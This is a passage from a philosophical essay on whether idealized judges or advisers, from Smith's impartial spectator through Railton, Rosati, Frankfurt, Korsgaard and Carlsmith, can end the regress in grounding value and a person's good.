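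The joint verdict therefore only partly passes the test of giving a single answer. It ranks Milton above Ogilby, but it doesn't rank either Horace or Ovid above the other. This matters little for art, since readers can enjoy both poets. It would matter more if the panel were choosing between altruism and egoism, because one person can't comfortably live by both.

We also need to know which differences are blameless. Hume tells critics to make allowances for the customs of other times, such as princesses fetching water from the spring. But he counts it as a flaw in a poem when an ancient poet describes cruelty without condemning it, and says that a man confident of his moral standard is right not to bend it for any writer. A critic must therefore drop some of the convictions of his age and country and keep others. Hume treats the difference between a prejudice and a sound moral conviction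 as already known. If we ask who decides which is which, we need a panel to judge morals before we can finish choosing the panel that judges poems.

### Appeals above the crowd

Adam Smith, Hume's friend, offered such a panel. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he argued that moral approval starts with people watching one another. A spectator imagines being in another person's situation and approves of that person's feelings if they match the spectator's own. Because everyone is also watched, people learn to see themselves as others see them.

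Other people are poor judges, though, if they lack the facts or have something to gain. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe gives the example of a child whose mother praises him for a drawing his brother made. The praise may please him at first, but he will probably come to find it unsatisfying because, like most people, he wants to deserve praise as well as get it. Later he may discount her praise of his own drawings, because she is his mother, and look for someone with no stake in the matter.

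Smith held that other people are our judges "only in the first instance". We can appeal their verdict to conscience, which he describes as an imagined spectator who is impartial and well informed. But this spectator is partly human, and when everyone around an innocent person is sure of his guilt, his own conscience may waver. Smith allows him one more appeal, to an all-seeing judge of the world, who can't be deceived.

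Each of these appeals is meant to correct a particular fault, unlike the jump from ten copies to a hundred. Bystanders may be ignorant or biased, and conscience can give way under their pressure. An all-seeing judge has neither weakness. If those are the only grounds for an appeal, there are none for appealing further. Smith's highest court is final because it can't be wrong, whereas a country's supreme court can be wrong and is final because the law makes it so.

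Idealizers can't easily end the regress by appealing to God. The accused man needs a judge who knows whether he did it, which is an ordinary fact. But if idealizers want God's approval to make conduct right, they still have to explain why this all-knowing judge counts rather than another who would approve of something else. The innocent man also can't hear the verdict while he is alive, so the appeal comforts him but gives him little guidance.

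### Is there a top without God?

Philosophers have since tried to keep the highest court without the theology. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed an ideal observer who knows all the non-ethical facts and whose reactions settle what is right. Firth admitted that any plausible description of this observer would be a partial description of God. Ben-Moshe objects that we can't tell how such a being would react, or see why its reactions should bind us.

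Kawall (2006) answers the worry about knowledge well in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*. We can predict how a bat will react to something without being able to navigate by echo, and we can be fairly sure that an all-knowing observer would condemn torture without knowing everything ourselves. This answer helps us find out the verdict, but it doesn't explain why such a remote judge's verdict should have a claim on us. That is the harder part of Ben-Moshe's objection, and it resembles the doubt about Fido.

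Ben-Moshe prefers to stop lower down, at an improved version of Smith's imagined spectator. This spectator needs only the relevant facts, impartiality and sympathy, which ordinary people can more or less acquire. They do so in two stages. At first, people imagine a spectator who applies their own society's standards fairly. A slaveholder's spectator might be perfectly fair to other slaveholders and ignore slaves. But if the slaveholder learns more about the people he owns, and imagines first being in their place and then being one of them, he may come to count their interests equally with his own. His spectator then represents people in general and can condemn his own society's practices.

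John Newton, an English captain of slave ships who became an abolitionist, went through something like this. In 1788 he wrote against the claim that Africans were savages without delicate feelings. He had lived among them, and had often slept in their towns in a house full of goods with only a mat for a door, which he thought no sane man would risk in London. He also described what the captives must have felt when they were carried aboard, many of them afraid they had been bought to be eaten. Ben-Moshe grants that Newton's conversion to Christianity may explain part of the change. The example shows that people can change in this way, but not that everyone with the same experience would come to share Newton's view.

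Ben-Moshe also has to explain why the right judge is an impartial one. He admits that his account assumes a link between morality and impartiality, but calls the assumption modest, because even slaveholders think disputes among themselves call for an impartial judge. The account must then extend impartiality to everyone else, so it doesn't build the answer into the definition. But it leaves a gap, because a slaveholder could be impartial in every dispute he recognizes and still insist that slaves have no standing in any of them. If he relies on false beliefs about Africans, accurate information will refute them. If he knows the facts and doesn't care, only sympathy can move him, and Ben-Moshe has to count the slaveholder's lack of sympathy as a defect in a judge.

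Ben-Moshe takes up a dilemma, posed by the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, about who approves of the spectator. If the spectator reviews his own reactions, he will always approve, since he would react the same way again. If someone else reviews them, we have to ask why that second judge isn't the moral standard instead. Ben-Moshe gives the review to the ordinary person whose moral judgements the spectator corrects. She asks whether she could recognize the spectator as the best version of herself, and so decides whether he is someone whose corrections she can accept.

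But by what standard does she decide, and who approves of that standard? Ben-Moshe makes three replies. He says that the review only serves to reassure us that the spectator is a suitable standard, and that the correctness of the spectator's moral judgements doesn't depend on it. He also suggests that someone who identifies wholeheartedly with the spectator has in effect answered all the higher questions at once. The third reply, which he considers perhaps the most important, is that human beings couldn't understand a standard higher than their own ideal selves, or wouldn't care about it if they could.

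The reply about reassurance would stop the regress most cleanly, because nothing would depend on the higher levels. But it fits badly with Ben-Moshe's own argument against Firth, that an observer we can't identify with has no clear authority over us. If being recognizable is part of what gives the spectator authority, the review does more than reassure. The appeal to human limits is more persuasive, because someone who thinks value depends on human responses has a good reason not to look for it beyond anything humans could respond to, and this rules out galaxy Joe.

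It still leaves more than one possible judge. The altruist might be able to recognize her best self both in someone who had read the novel and in someone who hadn't. Ben-Moshe narrows the choice by appealing to the desire to deserve approval. He thinks nearly everyone has this desire and that following it through leads to the impartial spectator. He accepts that ideal selves will still differ between societies, since Smith thought that the thrift expected of a citizen of Amsterdam might look like stinginess in a Polish nobleman. The spectator sets limits that hold for everyone, such as the ban on slavery, and leaves the rest to local custom.

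So there can be a highest court without God, for people who already want to deserve an impartial judge's approval. Ben-Moshe doubts that many adults lack this desire entirely. If some do, he suggests, we may not want to call them distinctively human, and we wouldn't know how to apply moral standards to them. Someone without the desire could reasonably reply that this explains why the court needn't hear him but gives him no reason to accept it.

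## The fully informed adviser and the actual person's consent

A person's own good looks like an easier case than morality. Few people are indifferent to how their own lives go, even if they can be indifferent to whether an impartial judge would approve of them, and the panel can be a better-informed and more rational version of the person. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed an account of this kind in 1986. In the definition that Murphy (1999) quotes, a person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he considered his situation with full and vivid information about it and himself, and made no errors in his thinking or in fitting means to ends.

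Suppose Ana wants to enter a convent because she loves choral singing and expects to sing for hours every day. But this convent runs a nursing home, and the sisters sing for half an hour in the morning and spend the rest of the day feeding patients and changing sheets. Ana's adviser, the version of her who meets Railton's conditions, knows this. She also knows how the work would feel in its tenth year, and how it would feel to conduct a school choir instead. Knowing all this, she wants Ana to want to conduct the choir. On Railton's account, conducting the choir is therefore what is good for Ana, whatever Ana wants now.

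The definition has to include both wants, the adviser's own and the one she wants Ana to have. The adviser doesn't want to spend a month at the convent as a guest, because she already knows what a guest would find out. But she may well want Ana to want to go, since Ana doesn't know. If a person's good were whatever a fully informed person would want for her own life, nobody would ever benefit from a guidebook or a trial run. Murphy notes that Railton is the only one of the theorists being compared who uses a want about a want.

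Richard Brandt appealed to the desires that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which Loeb (1995) describes as roughly the fullest possible criticism and correction by facts and logic. According to Murphy, Brandt's judge needs to know only established facts, whereas Railton's has full information. If a fact nobody has yet established would put Ana off the choir, the two judges will disagree about what is good for her.

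So far the adviser has only corrected a mistake about means, as a bystander might by warning the man with the petrol. Ana wanted a life of singing and had picked the wrong way to get it. The account is harder to assess if she knows about the sheets and is still considering the convent because she wonders whether to become a more devout and less worldly person.

### An adviser with other feelings

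Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argued that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and that full information can break the connection. Norlin (1995), in a review of the article, illustrates this with a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her fully informed adviser must be able to empathize with her friends to appreciate how much this hurts them. The woman may lack that ability, so she may not care that her adviser wants her to stop. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with chocolate.

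Railton wanted to avoid this kind of estrangement. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, quotes his remark that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that his good might fail to engage him in any way. But Railton required only that a person's good attract him "at least if he were rational or aware". The tactless woman's adviser is rational and aware, and she cares about the friends, so Railton's condition is met even though the woman herself remains unmoved.

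Norlin treats it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers wanted for them. That seems only half right, because a survey could show how many people would listen, but not whether those who wouldn't are making a mistake.

Rosati also objected that full information accounts identify a person with her current motives, although she may have an ideal of herself that conflicts with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are among a person's motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, her adviser speaks for a wish she already has. This is a good answer for her, and perhaps for most people, but not for someone who is proud of her bluntness.

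### Every life at once

Rosati also doubted that such an adviser could exist. She suggests that we would like to compare our possible lives from a single standpoint that takes in how each life would look to the person living it. Ana's adviser would have to see the convent as someone who has been a nun for twenty years sees it and, at the same time, see the school as a choir mistress does.

The careful ice cream tasting that Sobel describes makes it look feasible for one adviser to appreciate different lives, since one person can try every flavour. But Norlin points out, on Rosati's behalf, that choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is choosing whether to develop certain feelings or stifle them. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must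 already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

The adviser could instead live the lives one after another, but then the order might change her. After twenty years of prayer, the school might seem noisy and trivial, while after twenty years of teaching, the convent might feel like a prison. We could wipe her memory between lives and restore all the memories at the end, but a devout woman who received them might weigh them differently from a worldly one. We would therefore have to decide which of these women the adviser should be before she could tell Ana which to become.

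Norlin observes that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine the adviser leads to vexing problems, not that the adviser is impossible. He adds that the arguments count only against an adviser who knows everything about the options. An adviser who knew as much as the person can know would be more familiar, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept one. But what Ana can know depends on how she lives. Ten years in the convent might teach her things about prayer that she can't understand at twenty-five, and might also leave her unable to see why anyone would want a career.

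### Asking Ana first

In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Rosati proposed a remedy, which she called two-tier internalism. Internalism in this sense is the view that nothing can be good for a person unless it is able to engage her. On Rosati's version, something can be good for Ana only if it meets two conditions:

1. There are circumstances in which Ana, if she were in them, would want it for her actual self.
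2. Ana, thinking under "ordinary optimal conditions", would accept those circumstances as the ones to heed, so that what she would want in them matters to her.

Norlin reports that a person in ordinary optimal conditions is free of emotional distress and takes account of the information available to her. Sobel describes her as "sober and aware".

This ratification has two levels. The adviser judges the convent, Ana judges whether the adviser is well placed to advise her, and nobody judges Ana. In most earlier schemes, approval came from someone with more time, more knowledge or less bias, but here the less idealized judge approves the more idealized one. Ben-Moshe gives an ordinary person a similar review of the impartial spectator, but he can treat that review as mere reassurance, whereas Rosati makes it part of what it takes for something to be good for a person.

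The test does much better than self-ratification because it wouldn't count a hypnotized Ana's approval of her own hypnosis. Ana chooses when she isn't hypnotized, and she would presumably refuse to heed anything she wanted in a trance. The tactless woman's adviser may also fail the test, if the woman sees no reason to listen to someone so tender-hearted.

Ana can still be wrong about the convent, because an adviser she accepts may correct her, but under ordinary optimal conditions she can't be wrong about which adviser to accept. Carlsmith's complaint that actual attitudes conflict and leave no room for error therefore still applies, but only to her choice of adviser. The test also doesn't guarantee a single answer. Ana might be equally willing to hear from an adviser who had lived in the convent first and from one who had started at the school. Since Rosati's conditions only limit what can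 be good for a person, both the convent and the choir could meet them.

### Who chose the ordinary good conditions?

Suppose Ana first felt called to the convent in the weeks when her father was dying. When she is calm, she attributes the feeling to grief, but when she is grieving, she thinks that calm people, herself included, avoid thinking about what matters. The requirement of freedom from distress favours the calm Ana. If we say that the requirement reflects Ana's own view of when she thinks best, we have to add that this is her view when she is calm. If the requirement comes from Rosati, then someone other than Ana has helped to choose her adviser.

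The other half of the requirement, which concerns available information, also favours a side. The altruist hasn't read the novel that would make her an egoist, whether by corrupting or enlightening her, but she could borrow it from a library this afternoon. If its contents count as available information, an egoist will decide which advisers to heed; otherwise an altruist will, and she may be sober in either case.

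We could ask a further Ana, under conditions suitable for deciding which conditions are suitable, but that starts the regress again. Rosati could more sensibly say that Ana's consent counts without further consent to the state in which she gives it. Kawall, defending ideal observers against the charge that nobody could be sure of their reactions, describes a similar response in the theory of knowledge. If knowing something required knowing that you know it, you would also have to know that you know that you know it, and so on forever. Most epistemologists have dropped the requirement instead of trying to meet it.

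Epistemologists have an advantage, though. Kawall favours theories on which people can have knowledge because their judgements are reliable. Someone with good eyesight can know that a bus is coming without first proving that her eyes work, because there is a bus and her eyes tend to detect buses. But on Rosati's test there is no independent fact about which adviser Ana ought to heed, so we can't say she is better at detecting it when calm.

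The best defence of the ordinary conditions is that nearly everyone already accepts them, including Ana in most of her moods, so applying them to her imposes little that is foreign to her. Doctors discount consent from a delirious patient, and people discount promises they made after too much wine. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on wide agreement about delirium and drunkenness, and there is no such agreement about grief or religious fervour. We could require Ana's consent in all her ordinary states, grieving and calm alike, but if she consents in some and not in others, she may have no adviser about the convent.

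Hawkins instead looks at how a person responds to a good once she has it. She imagines a newspaper writer, Samia, who gets neither pleasure nor happiness from writing, sees no value in it and does it for the money. It is very hard to believe that writing is good in itself for Samia. Hawkins concludes that nothing is good in itself for a person unless she responds well to it at the time, or would if she were aware of it. But Hawkins doesn't require a person to be drawn to a good she doesn't yet have. The best choice may involve so great a change that the person doesn't recognize it as good beforehand.

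Hawkins prefers her requirement to Rosati's, and it has the advantage of not depending on Ana's mood when she chooses. If Ana would flourish as a nun, her present reluctance doesn't count against the convent. But a nun whom the sisters had hypnotized into contentment would also respond well to her life. Hawkins offers only a necessary condition, so she needn't accept that this life is good for the nun, but she would need something else to rule it out. Rosati's requirement of consent beforehand does that.

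### A watch that couldn't be wrong

Rosati argued about which idealized self has authority. David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) argued that an anti-realist has no good reason to consult an idealized self at all, since a person's wants are supposed to make things good for her. Sobel repeats Enoch's example of a watch. We might charge its battery to find out the time more reliably, but we would have no reason to do so if the watch's reading determined what time it was.

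Enoch looked for other reasons to idealize. An adviser's verdicts may fit our convictions about what is good for people better than what those people actually want does. But we could in principle invent many theories that fit those convictions equally well, and Enoch thought a theory needs more support than that. David Lewis had pointed out that people try to imagine their options fully before deciding what is good for them. Enoch replied that they do so because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value and that imagining clearly helps them see those facts. An anti-realist who rejects this belief can't use the practice as evidence for idealizing.

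The idealizer could admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and propose a revision that keeps the habit of imagining things fully but drops the belief that value is independent of our responses. Enoch conceded that his argument doesn't apply to this proposal. Sobel thinks this is a major concession, because Brandt, Railton and Lewis all presented their theories as revisions of this kind. But the concession doesn't settle which revision to adopt. Someone who wanted calm judges and someone who wanted passionate ones could both claim to be removing the confusion from ordinary practice.

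Enoch thinks that without a special reason to idealize, someone who bases value on desire should count people's actual desires. The convent would then be good for Ana while she still imagines days of singing, and almost nobody believes that it would be. He suspects idealizers of starting from actual desires and changing the theory wherever they dislike its answers. Sobel finds this suspicion odd, because people rigging a theory to get the answers they wanted would be unlikely to choose a judge whose answers, critics complain, nobody can predict.

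### Which of Ana's own wants?

Sobel also denies that actual desires are the natural place to start. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the resulting desires would be alien. If Enoch's point is that a person's good mustn't be foreign to her, counting every actual desire is a poor way to ensure it, because people are sometimes alienated from their own desires, as Harriet is from her wish for a colleague to suffer.

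Donald Hubin offers a compromise that counts only what a person actually wants for its own sake, and uses information to find out how she can get it. If Ana entered the convent and found it bleak, her disappointment would be a sign that she had wanted convent life only for the singing, not for its own sake. Hubin thus does not appeal to an imaginary adviser. Robert Noggle similarly gives priority to the desires a person most strongly identifies with.

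Enoch responded that Hubin and Noggle face the same challenge as the idealizers, because they too have to say why some desires count and others don't. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to stop the regress at a person's actual attitudes. Ana actually wants to sing, to please God, to sleep late and to stop wanting to sleep late. If all of these desires count equally, they give her conflicting guidance. If only some count, there has to be a reason for selecting those, just as there has to be a reason for idealizing.

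### How far accuracy goes

Sobel's own reason for idealizing is that an ill-informed desire is really for the option as the person falsely imagines it. He thinks the judge should have what Henry Sidgwick called "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". Enoch rejects Sobel's defense in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He begins by observing that philosophers who build value out of people's responses usually privilege some actual responses over others. Sobel does this too, but he can reply that it would be perverse to prefer desires that are less truly for the thing desired.

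I think this answer ends the regress for ordinary ignorance. If Ana asks why her adviser has to know about the sheets, we can tell her that otherwise the adviser would be judging a different convent. Ana doesn't need a second adviser to approve this reply, because she already wants to know what she would be getting. We can check whether the adviser's picture is accurate by looking at the laundry rota.

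The answer also covers ignorance that isn't a mistake about means, such as not knowing what pineapple tastes like because you have never eaten it. If drunk people forecast badly, it also explains why an adviser should be sober. It gives much weaker support for requiring the adviser to be calm. If the grieving Ana expects the convent to be worse than it is, we can correct her, but if she and the calm Ana expect the same life in every detail, we can't choose between them on grounds of accuracy.

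Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked how different its roles in a theory of value can be. In Ana's case, we can at least distinguish correcting her picture of the options from changing the person who responds to it. Sobel's reason for idealizing justifies correcting the picture. It would justify changing Ana only if she couldn't have an accurate picture without changing.

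The tactless woman may be in that position. She can learn from a list that her friends feel humiliated, but Sobel requires more, since an accurate understanding of an option includes what it would be like. If she can't imagine humiliation without starting to care about it, then giving her the forecast changes what she wants for its own sake. Rosati's objection then applies again, because the woman can ask why she should heed someone who has acquired feelings she lacks. If she can imagine the humiliation perfectly and still not care, the forecast is complete and she is still blunt. Sobel can't then call her misinformed, and if we want a kinder judge, we need a reason other than accuracy.

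Sobel accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide a perfect forecast. He adds that he, Rosati, David Velleman and Don Loeb had each argued in earlier articles that it was hard to see how anyone could have a perfect forecast for every possible life. This is less of a problem for Ana because she has to compare only two lives, and a few honest conversations with nuns and teachers might tell her most of what she could use.

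Suppose Ana learns that if she became a nun, she would be glad she had entered the convent, and that if she became a choir mistress, she would be glad she hadn't. Both forecasts may be accurate, but she still has to decide which of these women to become.

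## Ending the regress by commitment

Ana can't learn from more forecasts which of the two women to become, but she can still decide. If her decision could count without anyone's approval, the regress would stop there. Some of the most careful work on this idea began with a different question, about which of a person's desires are truly her own.

### A desire about a desire

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants to stay off it. The addict wants the second desire to be the one that moves him, and Frankfurt calls this kind of want a second-order volition. By siding with that desire, the addict makes it more truly his own. If the craving wins anyway, he can meaningfully claim that "a force other than his own" moved him (quoted on a Pomona College course page). Frankfurt contrasts him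 with a "wanton", who may also have conflicting desires but has no preference about which wins.

A second-order volition resembles a very small panel, since it is an attitude that approves or rejects another attitude. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why this approval should settle anything. A second-order volition is itself only a desire, so adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire. Suppose that on some evenings the addict also wants to stop being such a prig and let the craving win. He then has two conflicting second-order volitions and may not care which prevails. A third-order volition could favor one of them, but we could then ask why the third-order volition counts.

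Frankfurt saw that the series might have no end, and that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep a person from continuing it forever. But he thought people could stop without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with one of their first-order desires. Such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, he wrote, and leaves no further question to ask. Watson replied that if "decisive" only means that the person won't let the series continue, stopping is still arbitrary. Adrian Piper similarly objects that if a matter is unresolved, a careful observer will keep finding questions in it, and nobody can remove them by deciding that there are none.

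Watson's own solution was to distinguish what people desire from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in it. His values are the principles and ends that he would set out, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Watson argues that when people deliberate, they usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to win. The addict wants his craving to lose because he judges it better to stay off the drug, so he doesn't need a still higher-order desire to support that want.

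I find this more convincing than Frankfurt's account of what it is to value something, but it doesn't help an idealizer much. The grieving Ana would object to the word "cool", as she might object to Rosati's requirement of calm. And the addict's judgement that it is better to stay off the drug is a judgement of value, which on the idealizing view is correct only if a suitable panel would endorse it.

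### Checking a sum

Frankfurt answered the charge of arbitrariness in a 1987 essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, by comparing a person who reflects on her desires with someone who checks a sum. A shopkeeper who adds up the day's takings can check the total, then check the check, and so on indefinitely. If she stops because she is bored, her stopping gives her no reason to trust the total. But she may stop because she is sure of the total, or because another check would take more effort than the small remaining chance of error justifies.

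Frankfurt calls a commitment decisive if the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would require her to change her mind. The shopkeeper expects to get 1,286 however many times she adds the figures correctly. This is what Frankfurt now meant by saying that a commitment resounds through the higher orders. She doesn't have to carry out the endless checks, because she already has good reason to believe she knows how they would turn out.

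That answers Watson in the shopkeeper's case, because she stops for a reason that isn't another desire. But the figures on her receipts determine the total, whatever she believes about it, so an accurate check differs from a careless one. We trust her repeated additions because she is unlikely to make the same mistake each time. If she got 1,286 every time because she was too stubborn to accept any other number, the repetition would give us no reason to trust the total.

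Suppose the altruist wants to commit herself to altruism in Frankfurt's way. She has to believe that no further accurate inquiry would require her to change her mind, and she already knows that reading the novel would change it. She can commit herself decisively only if reading the novel is a kind of brainwashing rather than accurate inquiry, and Frankfurt's definition doesn't settle which it is. Once she has read the novel, she may be able to commit herself to egoism without any reservation. A hypnotized judge could do the same, and his prediction that he won't change his mind might well be true.

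The same problem arises if we try to justify stopping by weighing the effort of continuing against the risk of error. The shopkeeper can weigh ten more minutes of work against the risk of being a few pounds out, but we can't work out what the altruist would lose by stopping too early unless we already know what is valuable for her.

Frankfurt could fairly reply that he was asking which desires belong to a person, not what is valuable, and that a decision may create the answer to his question instead of discovering it. He thought that when people decide between conflicting desires, they make one fully their own, and the other becomes an "outlaw". In the lecture notes *Identification*, Holton (2009) observes that this is quite unlike checking a sum. Someone can embrace one desire and reject another without expecting every later review to agree. He also asks whether people couldn't identify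 with a belief while suspecting that they might one day reopen the question. People certainly commit to marriages and careers this way.

This seems right to me, but it leaves Frankfurt without his answer to Watson. The shopkeeper doesn't stop arbitrarily, because she has grounds for thinking that more checking would confirm her result. If the addict doesn't need such grounds, we still have to ask why his decision has any more authority than his craving.

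Decisions also needn't add up to a coherent set of values. Holton points out that a person might decide in favour of A over B, B over C, and C over A. Suppose a man would put his career before his family, his family before his music, and his music before his career, and that he gives up the loser of each comparison for good. If he starts with career and family, he gives up family, and music then beats career. If he starts with family and music, he gives up music, and career then beats family. If he starts with music and career, he ends up with family. He may be wholehearted about every decision, yet what he is left with depends on which comparison he makes first.

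In a later essay, Frankfurt accepted that people might be wrong to expect never to revise their central desires. He said this shows only that wholehearted commitment carries a risk, not that the risk is unjustified. Piper's book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* replies that someone who admits no doubt about the expectation has failed to take the risk seriously, so her commitment is unjustified. This is too strict as a rule for ordinary life, since surgeons and newlyweds reasonably go ahead despite doubts they take seriously. But the surgeon's doubt makes sense because the operation may fail, whereas an anti-realist would have to explain what the altruist is risking if her commitment determines whether she is right.

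Frankfurt also looked for a limit that people don't choose. Someone may have a good reason to do something, want to do it and be well placed to do it, yet be unable to go through with it. He took this as a sign that the act would violate one of her deepest commitments. Piper replies that a utilitarian who finds such an act unthinkable may have been wrong to believe she would do anything to maximize utility. Also, what people can't bring themselves to do probably doesn't always express what they value. Watson describes a man who was brought up to think divorce is always wrong and is still averse to it, though he sees no justification for staying married. If he couldn't bring himself to sign the papers, that might reflect only his upbringing.

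### What a person must already value

Watson noticed that people can disown some of their ends only from the standpoint of other ends that they keep. Nobody can disown all of them at once and still have a point of view from which to act. He didn't claim that everyone's standpoint has anything in particular in common. Christine Korsgaard did, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), and her argument goes roughly as follows:

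1. People can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons in order to act.
2. They find reasons in their practical identities, which are descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a mother, a nurse or somebody's friend.
3. They can question any of these identities and give up most of them, but they can't do without any identity at all, because they would then have no reason to do one thing rather than another.
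4. The need for some identity or other doesn't come from being a mother or a nurse. It comes from being human, in the sense of being a creature that has to act for reasons.
5. Anyone who treats anything as a reason is therefore already treating her own humanity as valuable.

Suppose a nurse wonders why she should stay with a frightened patient after her shift ends. She may answer that this is what a good nurse does, and then wonder why being a good nurse matters. Korsgaard would have her keep asking until she reaches her need to live by some such identity. If the nurse then asks what reason she has to value her own humanity, in Korsgaard's view she already relies on its value by asking for a reason. This stopping point doesn't need a panel's approval, and the nurse doesn't have to choose it.

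The philosopher G. A. Cohen, replying in the same book, asked about a mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and has no time for kindness to strangers. When he is tempted to shirk some hideous task, he has to steel himself, and he may feel that he couldn't live with himself if he gave in. If people's obligations come from the identities they endorse on reflection, he seems obliged to maim and kill, just as the nurse is obliged to stay with the patient.

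Korsgaard accepted part of this, agreeing that the mafioso's code gives him an obligation of a kind. But she held that people who reflect ought to continue until they reach an answer that leaves no further question, and he has stopped at his code. If he asked why it matters to be strong and honourable, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does. He would then have to value humanity in other people too, and so give up being a mafioso.

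On Korsgaard's account, a mafioso has made a mistake however sure he is that he will never change his mind. An anti-realist would like to be able to say this about him, but Frankfurt could not, because such a mafioso could be as decisive as anyone.

Whether the mafioso has made a mistake depends on steps in the argument that he could resist. He needs to act for reasons, but he can need something without valuing it. Frankfurt's addict, for example, needs the drug but would gladly be rid of the need. And even if the mafioso values his own humanity, it doesn't follow that he must value anyone else's. Korsgaard argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private to one person. On her view, if a man is tormenting a stranger and the stranger tells him to stop, he can't hear the words as mere noise, and in understanding them he acknowledges that he has been given a reason. But the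 mafioso can surely understand the stranger's words and take them only as information about how the stranger feels.

Even a successful argument would leave Ana's question open, because she could value humanity as a nun or as a choir mistress. Korsgaard would refer her to her practical identities, but those are what she is trying to choose between. The philosopher Sharon Street also starts from what valuing involves, but doesn't expect it to lead everyone to the same values.

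### Choosing without a standard

Carlsmith concludes that some choices have to create a standard instead of conforming to one. His copies can never finish their work because each is trying to meet a standard that only more copies could supply. He makes the same point with a simpler theory, on which people should do whatever they would do with full information. Suppose Joe has full information and must choose between the puppies and the mirrored machines. He should choose whatever he would choose, but he would try to choose what he should, so he is back at his original question. If he simply chose the puppies, he would be right by definition, but he can't decide by trying to find out what he will choose.

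Carlsmith admits that this circularity isn't a problem for every idealizing theory. People can want something without having decided to, so a theory that appealed to Joe's fully informed desires could still give him an answer. The example works best against theories that appeal to what fully informed people would choose or believe.

Carlsmith takes the contrast between passive and active ethics from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, she criticizes what she calls the Passivist View of rational agency. In *What is it to be a rational agent?*, she sums up the orthodoxy with the slogan that being rational is a matter of recognizing and responding to reasons. On her own Activist View, rational agents also create reasons. For example, by committing herself to writing a book, someone may give herself a new reason to work on it tonight. Carlsmith thinks that idealizers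 who defer to a panel are as passive as realists, although the facts they defer to are about hypothetical people. He believes they will have to make creative choices throughout the process of idealization, not only at the end when the information is in.

He warns that his view may differ from Chang's, and it does differ on an important point, the limits on what a commitment can do. In her theory, people create new reasons when their existing reasons run out, so the existing reasons set those limits. An anti-realist can rely only on limits that come from what people already care about.

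A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the murderous wizard in the Harry Potter books. On the idealizing view, cruelty would then be valuable for the friend, and his horror at it would be a mistake. Carlsmith answers that "your counterfactual self does not bind you." Perhaps the friend would become a Voldemort under conditions he had thought ideal, but he can decide for himself how to respond to that fact. He could reject this idealized self even if every way of idealizing him produced a Voldemort.

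This should comfort the friend, but it would comfort a cruel man just as well. If he learns that his idealized self would be gentle, he can treat that as one more fact about himself and carry on as before. If Carlsmith is right, we can tell him that he is wrong about what is valuable for him only if he already cares about something that his cruelty hinders.

The panel then remains only as a source of advice. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can visit any place or time and has unlimited patience, but isn't much cleverer than he is. He trusts this ghost a good deal. If it copied itself, altered its own mind and founded a civilization, he would trust its successors less and less as they grew stranger. Someone who only wants advice can trust the advisers gradually less without having to say exactly when they went wrong.

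Carlsmith says that a choice that creates a standard is "in a sense" infallible. A person can still base the choice on false beliefs, as Ana would if she thought that nuns spent all day singing. She can also fall short of a standard she has already adopted, as the altruist would if she committed herself to helping strangers and then gave her savings to a fraudulent charity. But once a person has the facts right, nothing could make the commitment itself correct or incorrect.

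Carlsmith recognizes that this is odd. When people wonder which books to read or which strange future self to trust, they feel that they could get the answer wrong. If there is no standard to meet, their choice looks arbitrary, like that of the donkey in the old story who stands between two equal bales of hay. Carlsmith says he has no worked-out account of how a creative choice differs from the donkey's, though he is moderately optimistic about finding one. He suggests that a person making a creative choice, unlike the donkey, isn't indifferent between the options.

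Chang argued in her earlier work on hard choices that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. If Ana's two lives were equally good, any small advantage would settle the matter, and she ought to become a nun if the convent offered her a slightly bigger room. That would be absurd, so she isn't in the donkey's position. But this only describes the choice Ana faces and doesn't give her a reason to choose one life over the other. If someone hypnotized her into choosing the convent, she wouldn't be indifferent either, yet she still wouldn't have a reason.

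It is also unclear how long such a commitment lasts. Thomas Hobbes remarked that a person who is bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes. Suppose Ana commits herself to the convent while she is grieving and withdraws the commitment a month later, when she is calm. If each decision creates its own standard, she is right both times. Carlsmith notes that some paths are harder or more fragile than others, and after twenty years as a nun Ana might find it very hard to leave. That difficulty would explain why she kept her commitment without showing that she should have kept it.

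## Constructivism all the way down

Ana's other values may bear on her commitment. Suppose she promised the sisters she would stay, and she thinks it shameful to break a promise. If she leaves after a month, we can criticize her by a standard she already accepts. The philosopher Sharon Street bases a theory of reasons on this kind of criticism. Her theory is a version of metaethical constructivism, which holds that a claim about what people have reason to do is true because certain people would arrive at it by following a certain procedure in certain conditions. The idealizing view is closely related, with the panel's deliberation as the procedure.

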